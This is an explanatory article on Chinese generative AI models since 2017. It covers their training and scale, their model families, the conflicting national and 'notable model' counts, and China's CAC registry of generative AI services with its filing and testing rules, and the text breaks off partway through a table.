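# Generative AI models from Chinese universities and companies since 2017, and what they show about China's capacity to build models

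## Generative models and the Chinese developers who have released them since 2017

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio, video or code, whereas older kinds of AI mostly classified or ranked things that already existed. Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and companies have released between a few dozen and well over a thousand such models since 2017, depending on who counts and how. The best known today are language models, including Qwen from the e-commerce group Alibaba, the models of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, and Kimi from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Anyone can download some of these models, while others run only on their makers' computers.

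The number of models a country releases is a limited guide to its ability to build them. One release may have taken months of training on thousands of chips and another a few days of adjusting somebody else's model, but a count weights them equally.

### How developers make a generative model

Almost all of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in the chain are called parameters, or weights. They start out random, so a new network produces gibberish. To train a language model, developers split a large body of text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeat this for billions or trillions of tokens. The trained model writes by picking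 a likely next token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Many image and video generators instead start from random noise and remove it in steps, but developers also train them by correcting many small errors.

This first long stage produces a base model. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, an early survey of 26 Chinese models, use "pre-trained model" in much the same sense, to mean a model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to many tasks. Adapting a model costs far less than training one from scratch. A developer can continue the training on a small set of chosen examples (fine-tuning), reward answers that pass some check (reinforcement learning), or train one model on the outputs of another (distillation). A model made by adapting an existing one is a derivative. For example, the state newspaper People's Daily reported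 in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that the screen maker BOE built its Blue Whale model for display factories from Chinese open models and its own production data. Ding and Xiao's survey also includes a derivative of a foreign model, Taiyi-Stable Diffusion, which is a Chinese version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Two numbers usually stand in for a model's scale. The parameter count gives the size of the network. Training compute gives the amount of arithmetic that went into training it, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb links the two:

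training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3, which the US company OpenAI announced in May 2020 and which early Chinese developers measured themselves against, has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In April 2021 the telecoms company Huawei and its partners released a larger model, PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, but according to Ding and Xiao the team stopped training after 40 billion tokens. That would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's figure.

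Parameter counts are even more misleading for mixture-of-experts models, in which the network contains many parallel blocks and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only about 104 billion of them are used for any one token, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The smaller number is the one to use in the rule of thumb above and when estimating the cost of running such a model.

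### Open-weight and closed models

After training a model, a developer can publish its parameters, or weights, or keep them private. Anyone may download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model under the terms of its licence. Chinese companies and newspapers generally call such models "open source", though People's Daily explains that the phrase refers mainly to the weights. Developers usually keep the training data and training code private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's application or a paid programming interface (API).

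Openly released models can still be hard to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it. Open release does give researchers more evidence about a model, because anyone can check its files, licence and download count, while closed models are known largely through what their makers announce.

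### From the Transformer to GLM-130B, 2017–2022

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper on machine translation. It described the Transformer, a network design in which every token in a passage can draw directly on the others, weighting each by its calculated relevance. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time. Because the Transformer processes a whole passage at once, developers could spread the training over many chips. Nearly every large language model since has been a Transformer or a close relative.

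A month later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep level with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI fields by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It covered AI in general, since large language models did not yet exist. Three state-backed laboratories that later helped build such models opened soon afterwards: Zhejiang Lab in September 2017, Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen in March 2018, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018.

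The first Chinese pre-trained language models came in 2019 and followed BERT, which Google released in 2018. The search company Baidu published ERNIE, Huawei published NEZHA, and researchers at Tsinghua University published a separate model also named ERNIE. Like BERT, these models learned by filling in hidden words, and people used them for search, classification and question answering. They did not write passages of text, so they are not generative models, although Baidu's later ERNIE models do write text.

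Ding and Xiao identify CPM, a December 2020 model from BAAI and Tsinghua, as China's first large-scale pre-trained model. It has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained for two weeks on 64 Nvidia chips. They estimate that training took 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Models then grew quickly. In April 2021 Alibaba released PLUG, with 27 billion parameters, and PanGu-α appeared a week later with 207 billion. The server maker Inspur reached 245 billion in October with Yuan 1.0, and Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab reached 260 billion in December with ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Mixture-of-experts models were far larger. Alibaba's M6-10T had ten trillion parameters in October 2021, and BaGuaLu, which Tsinghua, BAAI, Alibaba and Zhejiang Lab trained on a Chinese supercomputer, had 14.5 trillion in April 2022.

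Few of these models were trained with as much compute as their parameter counts would suggest. M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained with about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of GPT-3's compute. Yuan 1.0 is the clearest exception, since Inspur's researchers reported using slightly more compute than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The compute estimates are rough. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the text of Ding and Xiao's paper implies about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than seven times the 4.2 × 10²² in its table.

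The most famous release of 2021 was WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced that summer as having 1.75 trillion parameters. English-language media called it the largest language model anyone had trained. Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of separate models for text, images and combinations of the two, and that no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. A count of Chinese models based on that year's news would therefore depend on whether WuDao 2.0 was treated as one model, several or none.

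The race to build larger models slowed in 2022, after the British laboratory DeepMind published its work on a model called Chinchilla. The results indicated that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that more data could matter as much as more parameters. In August, Tsinghua, BAAI and the startup Zhipu AI released GLM-130B, a model for Chinese and English with 130 billion parameters. Users could download it and run it on a single server, but first had to apply, stating their background and purpose. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao tried to access the models in their sample and found only four that were open to the public in any form: GLM-130B, Yuan 1.0, and the platforms of BAAI and Baidu.

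### From the "hundred-model war" to trillion-parameter models, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 but did not offer it in China. Baidu presented its own chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023. Alibaba followed in April, and many other companies and institutes came later. The Chinese press called this the *bai mo da zhan*, or "hundred-model war". The consultancy CCID counted 64 new Chinese large language models between January and July 2023, according to Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023). Caixin wrote that by the end of the year, developers were moving from launching models to finding customers for them.

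The next turning point came from DeepSeek, whose release list dates its V3 model to 26 December 2024 and R1 to 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate working before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes the Chinese industry before R1 as largely closed, with open models mostly confined to research and niche uses. In the year after R1's release, Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face, the US company's platform for sharing models, to more than a hundred. Hugging Face has an interest in this account because open models are its business, and GLM-130B shows that Chinese open weights did not begin with DeepSeek. But the rise in Baidu's releases comes from Hugging Face's own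 platform data and is hard to dispute.

Open models then grew very large. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, a year later. Zhang (2026) cites Hugging Face figures for the first seven months of 2026 in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the state-owned Global Times. The largest open model from a Chinese laboratory had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, depending on the month, while the largest American one stayed below 130 billion in five of the seven months. The comparison excludes closed models, on which the leading US companies spend most of their effort.

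### The main families at the end of 2026

Developers now release models in families, with a shared name and a version number, and in several sizes. Most of the Chinese families got new versions in the autumn of 2026, though not all of these were open. Alibaba did not release the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. On 4 December it published a much smaller model from the same family, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Global Times covered that release the same day in *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, which also describes M4, the new flagship of the startup MiniMax. MiniMax had promised to open M4's weights but had not yet done so. The company says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters.

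Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has also promised to release the weights of GLM-5.4 once it finishes safety work, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters. In its own comparison, Z.ai rates the model level with others three or four times its size.

Tencent (2026), which owns the messaging service WeChat, announced Hy4, the latest of its Hunyuan models, on 4 November. It released the weights on 20 November under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as IT之家 reported in *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Baidu's newest model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, is smaller, and the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通 gave its size in *【ＡＩ】百度發布最新基礎模型文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu released the weights two weeks later, as TechNode reported in *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights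 with million-token context* (2026).

The figure of 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek's V4-Pro comes from *DeepSeek下一波大模型被指即将问世* (2026), a post on the portal 凤凰网. The post is mostly rumour about a different, unreleased model, so the figure deserves some caution.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers its Seed 2.1 models through its Doubao chatbot and an API (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). Its Seed research team, founded in 2023, has also released open models, including Seed-OSS in 2025 (聯合新聞網, *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*). The phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo), the Shanghai startup StepFun (Step) and the food-delivery company Meituan (LongCat) also published open-weight language models in 2025.

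| Family | Maker | Recent release | Parameters, total (active per token) | Weights, early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Closed; smaller Qwen4 model open | Stan; Global Times |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | V4-Pro, August 2026; V4.1-Flash-1017, October 2026 | 1.6 trillion (V4-Pro total) | Open | DeepSeek; 凤凰网 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Open | IT之家 |
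| GLM | Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM-5.4, November 2026 | About 750 billion | Promised | Mynavi News |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | M4, December 2026 | 2.74 trillion (66 billion) | Promised | MiniMax; Global Times |
| Hunyuan (Hy) | Tencent | Hy4, November 2026 | 770 billion (49 billion) | Open | IT之家 |
| ERNIE | Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, November 2026 | 280 billion (14 billion) | Open | 經濟通; TechNode |
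| Doubao / Seed | ByteDance | Seed 2.1, June 2026 | – | Closed | 杨 |
| MiMo | Xiaomi | – | – | Open models since 2025 | – |
| Step | StepFun | – | – | Open models since 2025 | – |
| LongCat | Meituan | – | – | Open models since 2025 | – |

Two models can differ much more in total parameters than in the number they use on each token. MiniMax's M4 has more than three and a half times as many parameters as Tencent's Hy4, but uses only about a third more on each token.

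## Counting the models: national totals and lists of notable models

Chinese developers had released 1,509 large models by July 2025, according to a government research institute. The research group Epoch AI lists about 30 notable models from China for all of 2025. The numbers differ partly because the institute's is a running total and Epoch's covers a single year. They also differ because government institutes and consultancies try to count every model that meets some minimum standard, while Epoch's researchers select the few that advanced the field or drew wide attention from other researchers.

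### National totals

In May 2023, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, part of the Ministry of Science and Technology, published a map of Chinese models with more than a billion parameters. The institute counted at least 79, according to China Daily's *Nation sets impressive pace on AI applications* (2023). Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, put the number above 70 using the same threshold, according to The Decoder's *Over 70 large language models already available in the Chinese market*.

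The consultancy CCID soon arrived at a much larger total, counting some 130 large language models launched by Chinese companies, universities and research institutes between 2019 and July 2023. Of these, 64 came out in the first seven months of 2023, about as many as in the previous four years.

New launches explain only part of the difference between the ministry's institute's count of 79 models and CCID's count of 130. CCID's figures imply that about nine models a month appeared in 2023, so perhaps twenty were launched between the end of May and the end of July. That leaves about thirty that CCID counted and the institute did not, possibly because they were too small for the institute's count.

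Caixin also reported CCID's estimate that the 64 Chinese launches made up 67 percent of the world total for the same months. That looks too high, because it implies that developers outside China launched only about 32 language models between January and July 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Meta released two generations of Llama. CCID probably counted a much larger share of small Chinese launches than of small foreign ones. The brokerage CLSA used the same total of 130 Chinese models but estimated that they were 40 percent of the world's, compared with 50 percent for the United States, according to Zee Business' *China approves over 40 AI models for public use in past six months*.

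The largest totals come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2024 it counted 1,328 large language models worldwide, of which 36 percent, or about 478, were Chinese, placing China second to the United States (China Daily, 2024). A year later the figures were 3,755 worldwide and 1,509 from China, which put China first. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) attributes the later figures to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, but Yicai Global (2025) attributes them to CAICT, which released them during the conference.

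If both counts used the same definition, Chinese developers released more than a thousand models in twelve months, a monthly rate more than nine times what CCID had found at the height of the "hundred-model war". Some of the rise is surely real, because open models had become much better and cheaper to adapt. But the 2024 figure was for large language models, while the 2025 figure was for large models, a term that in Chinese usage also includes systems for images, video and industrial data. The 2024 number was itself uncertain. In the same month that CAICT's figures implied 478 Chinese models, China Daily's *Multimodal LLMs pursuing AGI now* (2024) cited "official statistics" of just over 330.

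CAICT's count of companies gives another reason for doubt. Yicai Global reported that China had over 5,100 of the world's 35,000 or so AI companies, about 15 percent. If those firms had produced 40 percent of the world's large models, they would have released nearly four times as many models per company as firms elsewhere. Chinese companies may well release more models each, since so many decided in 2023 that they needed their own. But researchers in Beijing can find Chinese releases more easily than Korean or French ones, and a count that misses foreign models will overstate China's share.

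CAICT's worldwide count of 3,755 models must leave out nearly all the models on sharing platforms. *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), CAICT's annual report on the AI industry, put the number on Chinese platforms at 405,000 by December 2025. It gave this as 18 percent of the number on Hugging Face, which would put that number at about 2.25 million. China's total in the CAICT count therefore depends on how CAICT chose which models to include, and neither China Daily nor Yicai Global explained the rule.

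CAICT has not repeated the count in its main publications since. In its January 2026 report, its researchers wrote instead that the number of base models was shrinking and that far fewer companies were still actively developing and releasing new ones. If the academy is right, most of the growth in the broad totals comes from models that adapt a base model, often one built by somebody else. The academy's August 2026 figures, as reported by China Daily (2026), cover companies, of which China had more than 6,600 in June. They also show that the models-and-frameworks segment of the industry grew by 189 percent in 2025, far faster than applications or infrastructure, even as fewer companies were building base models.

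*中国大模型进化* (吕, 2026) reports that the organisers of the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference planned to show 261 large models. That is a count of exhibits, so it isn't comparable with the 1,509.

### What passes for a large model

Chinese statisticians have not settled on a rule for which models to count, so a national total is hard to interpret. CAICT's January report lists priority industry standards, including one for classifying and grading large models. Two others would define the boundaries of the AI industry and what makes a firm an AI company. China Daily reported in August that CAICT had led the drafting of those two to give official statistics a common definition.

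Counts that state a minimum size usually set it at a billion parameters. This is a low threshold, since even CPM, the 2020 model from BAAI and Tsinghua, has more than twice that many. It also doesn't separate models trained from scratch from adaptations of existing ones. CAICT's report mentions startups that built specialised tools, including Lawyer-LLaMA for legal questions and EduChat for teaching, on open models such as Meta's Llama 2 and the Chinese model Baichuan. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters almost unchanged, so a small team that adapts a seven-billion-parameter model for lawyers has a model well above the threshold.

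Some "large models" generate very little. The same report describes one for metallurgy that the state-owned research group China Iron and Steel Research released in May 2025. It mainly analyses the grain of metal samples, spots surface defects and tracks materials through a plant, although it can also write up its findings. It could reasonably be counted as a large model, but probably should not be counted as a generative one.

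Ding and Xiao published the list of models in their survey, so anyone can recount it and see how much the total depends on which models are counted. They picked 26 models from 2020 to 2022, mainly by parameter count and training compute, and noted that the list was not exhaustive. Two of the 26, ConSERT and NÜWA, have fewer than a billion parameters. ConSERT is a version of BERT with 345 million parameters that researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Meituan trained on a single chip in a few minutes. NÜWA, an image and video generator, has 870 million. Ding and Xiao give no parameter count for two more models. Eleven of the 26 work with images, video or sound, so a strict count of language models would exclude them.

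Counting only language models known to have at least a billion parameters gives 13, half the original list. These are among the best-documented Chinese models of their time, so the choice of counting rule could easily matter more for the hundreds of obscure models in the national totals.

Totals also depend on the unit counted, because developers release models in families. Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape* that a family generally appears once in the government's registry of AI services, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. A count of downloadable files would include every size and version separately. Neither method is wrong, but Alibaba's Qwen could count as one model or several dozen.

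### WuDao 2.0: one announcement, at least four models

BAAI's WuDao 2.0 shows how hard it can be to count even a single famous release. English-language reports described one model that could do everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold, but Ding and Xiao name four separate models that were part of it:

| Model | Purpose | Developers | Date in Ding and Xiao's table | Parameters |
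|---|---|---|---|---|
| M6 | Images and text | Tsinghua, Alibaba | March 2021 | 100 billion |
| CogView | Image generation | Tsinghua, Alibaba, BAAI | May 2021 | 4 billion |
| CPM-2 | Language | Tsinghua, BAAI | June 2021 | 11 billion, and a 198-billion mixture-of-experts version |
| WenLan 2.0 | Images and text | Renmin University and partners, including MIT | October 2021 | 5.3 billion |

Even added together, all the versions in the table have about 318 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the 1.75 trillion in the announcement.

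Someone counting Chinese models in 2021 could therefore have counted WuDao 2.0 as one model, based on the announcement, or counted the four models individually, making five if they treated the two versions of CPM-2 separately. If they had already counted M6 when it first appeared in March, they should have added only three or four. Someone who required a paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model would have counted none, because no such paper exists. Ding and Xiao gave each of the four models its own row and did not include a row for WuDao 2.0.

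Credit for the models is just as unclear. BAAI made the announcement, but Ding and Xiao name it as a developer of only CogView and CPM-2. A count by institution would have credited BAAI with a 1.75-trillion-parameter model if it relied on news coverage, but with a share in two much smaller models if it relied on the papers.

### Epoch AI's list of notable models

Epoch AI's researchers compile their list of models by hand, including a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance, or is highly cited. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses this list in its annual AI Index, the source of most press comparisons of "notable" American and Chinese models. The *AI Index Report 2026* warns that the list does not cover every AI model or developer.

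All three criteria depend on attention as well as quality. A developer who publishes test results in English is more likely to be noticed than one who quietly sells a model to Chinese hospitals. Citations also build up slowly, so a model may not qualify until a year or two after its release, which is one reason the figures for past years keep changing.

Stanford HAI counts a model for a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works at an institution based there. A model with authors at institutions in several countries can therefore count several times.

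Some models on Ding and Xiao's list are good test cases for this rule. WenLan 2.0 had contributors from universities in China, Saudi Arabia, Britain and the United States, so it would count for all four countries if Epoch's researchers judged it notable. AR-LDM, which illustrates stories, came from Alibaba and two Canadian institutions and would count for both China and Canada. NÜWA came from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, a Beijing laboratory that belongs to an American company. The rule is based on where a model's authors work, so it gives little information about who paid for the research or controls the result.

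Stanford HAI's 2026 edition uses a copy of Epoch's list from 12 February 2026. The world totals below come from that copy and may be slightly incomplete because they cover only models for which Epoch had recorded a type of access. The figures for the two countries are the ones Stanford HAI first published for each year, in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Notable models | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
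|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, February 2026 copy | 55 | 37 | 68 | 50 | 78 | 91 | 119 | 98 | 95 |
| United States, as first published | – | – | – | – | – | – | 61 | 40 | 50 |
| China, as first published | – | – | – | – | – | – | 15 | 15 | 30 |

### Why China's total did not double in 2025

China released slightly fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, although press coverage of the 2026 edition reported that its output had doubled, from 15 to 30. Those figures, in the bottom row of the table, come from different editions, and Epoch's researchers added many models to the list in between, including older ones. In the February 2026 copy of the list, every major region released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, so China's figure for 2024 must have been at least 31 by then.

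The published numbers also give a rough upper limit for the revised figure. The February 2026 copy has 98 models for 2024. The United States released fewer models in 2025 than in 2024, so it must have had at least 51 of those 98. That leaves at most 47 for China, unless several models had authors in both countries or the world total is missing some. Epoch's researchers had thus raised China's 2024 figure from 15 to between 31 and 47.

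By the same reasoning, the American figure rose from 40 to between 51 and 67, an increase of at most about two-thirds, whereas China's figure at least doubled. So the 2025 edition left out a larger share of the Chinese models than of the American models that Epoch's researchers later judged notable. The researchers may have been slower to notice Chinese releases, or they may have since widened the list in a way that favoured Chinese models. In either case, the 2025 edition made China look further behind than the revised list does.

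The report's web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), also gives different figures for 2025, with 59 notable models for the United States and 35 for China instead of 50 and 30. The page gives no reason for the changes, but the most likely one is that it uses a newer copy of Epoch's list. If so, the apparent worldwide fall in 2025 may have disappeared. The 14 extra models from the two countries would bring the 2025 total to about 109, well above the 98 for 2024, unless Epoch's researchers had also added a similar number to that year's list.

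Comparing countries within one copy of the list is safer than comparing years. Counts of 50 American models to 30 Chinese and of 59 to 35 both give China about three notable models for every five American ones. That ratio is much higher than the one to four in the first-published figures for 2023, but some of the increase must come from better coverage of Chinese models.

### How few developers are on the list

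A small number of companies account for most of China's notable models. Alibaba had 11 in 2025, behind only OpenAI, with 19, and Google, with 12. DeepSeek and Tsinghua University had four each. ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had three each, and MiniMax had two. The six Chinese companies had 26 entries between them, against a national total of 30. A joint model counts once for each of its makers, so those entries may represent fewer than 26 different models.

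The American list is at least as concentrated. OpenAI and Google together had 31 models against a national total of 50, and China's top two organisations had 15 against a total of 30.

Alibaba's lead is also recent. Epoch's researchers credit it with 25 notable models since 2014, 11 of them from 2025. Baidu has 13 since 2014, but only one from 2025. The 2025 counts are not a reliable measure of the two companies' relative productivity, because Alibaba publishes many versions of Qwen, in many sizes, and each can get a separate entry, while a developer that puts the same effort into a single flagship gets only one.

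Stanford HAI's chart of organisations lists only twenty. The bottom five have one model each and run in alphabetical order from the Allen Institute for AI to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, so other organisations with a single model seem to have been left out for lack of space. Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun and Meituan are not on the chart, so each had at most one notable model in 2025, even though the last three published open-weight models that year. A list of notable models can therefore leave out a lot, even from companies that plainly can build models.

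### The counts side by side

Both Epoch AI and Ding and Xiao publish their lists, so readers can check which models are included and dispute the choices. Most readers saw the CCID and CAICT totals in newspapers, which gave the numbers without listing the models.

China's share of the world total varies much less between counts than the number of models does. Apart from CCID's 67 percent, the shares in the table run from about a third to two-fifths. A loose definition adds both Chinese and foreign models, so it can make China's total many times larger without changing its share much. But the agreement is only rough support for any particular share, because two of the figures come from CAICT, whose coverage of foreign models is uncertain.

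| Who counted | Period | Rule or threshold | Chinese models | World total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Xiao | 2020–2022 | Selected by parameters and training compute | 26 | – | – |
| Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (China Daily) | To May 2023 | Over 1 billion parameters | 79 or more | – | – |
| Robin Li of Baidu (The Decoder) | To 2023 | Over 1 billion parameters | Over 70 | – | – |
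| CCID (Caixin); share from CLSA (Zee Business) | 2019 to July 2023 | Large language models, no size given | About 130 | About 325 | 40% |
| CCID (Caixin) | January–July 2023 | Large language models, no size given | 64 | About 96 | 67% |
| "Official statistics" (China Daily) | To July 2024 | Not given | Over 330 | – | – |
| CAICT (China Daily) | To July 2024 | Large language models, no size given | About 478 | 1,328 | 36% |
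| CAICT (China Daily; Yicai Global) | To July 2025 | Large models, no size given | 1,509 | 3,755 | 40% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 edition of the AI Index | 2023 | Notable models | 15 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, 2025 edition of the AI Index | 2024 | Notable models | 15 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 copy (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | Notable models | At least 31 | 98 | 32% or more |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 copy (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | Notable models | 30 | 95 | 32% |
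| Epoch AI, AI Index web page (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | Notable models | 35 | – | – |

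## What the government's registry of AI services records

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, publishes the name and maker of every generative AI service it has cleared for the Chinese public. By 31 October 2026 it had cleared 1,245, according to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Unlike the CCID and CAICT totals, this one comes with a list of entries that anyone can check. But the CAC keeps the list to control what people in China see online, so it covers services on offer and includes little about how their makers built them.

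### Who has to file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to assess the security of a service and file it with the regulator if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the rules in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API.

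The Measures do not define that phrase. Officials have applied it to nearly all chatbots and image generators open to the public, and perhaps to some products meant only for business customers, according to the 2024 article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, interviewed Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process.

Companies do not have to file models that only their own staff use, and universities do not have to file models they never offer to the public. The registry also omits military research and the overseas operations of Chinese companies, according to Qian, who analysed it for the newsletter ChinaTalk. If foreign developers who serve Chinese users from abroad break the rules, the CAC can have their services blocked.

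The registry leaves out many Chinese models. Bit Wise reported that in May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which only about 45 percent had completed filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic research institutions, and some of those institutions probably never meant to put their models online.

### From application to filing number

The CAC already ran a registry of algorithms when the Measures took effect. Rules from March 2022 required companies to file influential recommendation algorithms within ten working days of launching them. That August the CAC published the first thirty entries, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a US think tank. Later that year the government extended the requirement to "deep synthesis", a term that largely overlaps with generative AI. Companies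 still have to file these algorithms, but Bit Wise found the process to be mostly a formality.

Filing a generative AI service is a separate and harder procedure. A guide from Guangzhou's municipal government lays it out roughly as follows:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It tests its own model and writes a security assessment report. It also gathers its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
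3. It sends all this to the provincial office with two kinds of test account, one with the service's extra content filters and one without.
4. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they find problems, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
5. The provincial office passes the application to the CAC in Beijing, whose staff review the documents and the model a second time.
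6. If the model passes, the CAC issues a filing number, which the company must display in its product. If not, the company has to start a new filing.

Qian estimates that the review usually takes two to five months, so dates in the registry tend to lag the models by about three months. Lawyers told Bit Wise of repeated rounds of testing and further fine-tuning. One said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The CAC publishes only the models that pass, so outsiders don't know how many are stuck in review.

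Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to a licence. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators in practice withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, while Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely had to register their assessments with local offices. The interviews in Bit Wise support Sheehan's view for generative AI, because officials test models with questions before launch and can hold them back. An entry in the registry is therefore better evidence of a working system than a press release.

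### What the officials test

The test questions and pass marks come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks under five headings: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

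A developer has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks. Two more sets, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass just by training its model to avoid politics.

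The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the sampled material is illegal or harmful. It sets pass marks for content but none for reasoning or coding ability, and developers need only show that they have taken measures to improve accuracy. A small adaptation of another developer's model can therefore receive the same kind of filing number as a trillion-parameter flagship model.

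### Filing a model and registering an application

An application that directly calls a filed model goes through a lighter procedure, which the CAC calls registration. The provincial office handles it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report. The application receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number. By the end of October 2026, 955 applications had completed this procedure, in addition to the 1,245 filed services.

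Services registered in May and June 2026 included Didi's customer-service bot, a health assistant from a hospital in Gansu and a general assistant from the appliance maker Gree, according to *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026). Gree calls its product a "large model" even though it is on the list of applications, so names alone are a poor guide to which companies have trained their own models.

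It is unclear whether companies that download an open model and run it unchanged on their own servers need a full filing. Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies on the website of the consultancy AppInChina, says that anyone who deploys a model independently needs one. Qian groups such companies with those that deploy a model through an API. If Sabio is right, some of the 1,245 filed services required no training by the companies that filed them.

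### How fast the registry has grown

The CAC had accepted 64 services by December 2023 and 188 by August 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024) recorded 302 by the end of 2024, including 238 added that year. Growth then slowed, with the total rising by 44 to 346 by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

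The CAC accepted 446 services in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It accepted only 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The monthly pace doubled in the spring. It rose again in the summer, to more than 60 services a month, according to figures in 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

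The table gives each period's growth as a monthly average because the periods differ in length. It treats the August 2024 figure as an end-of-month total. The April 2026 row adds that spring's new entries to the February totals.

| Date | Services filed | New per month | Growth per month | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | – | – | Cui |
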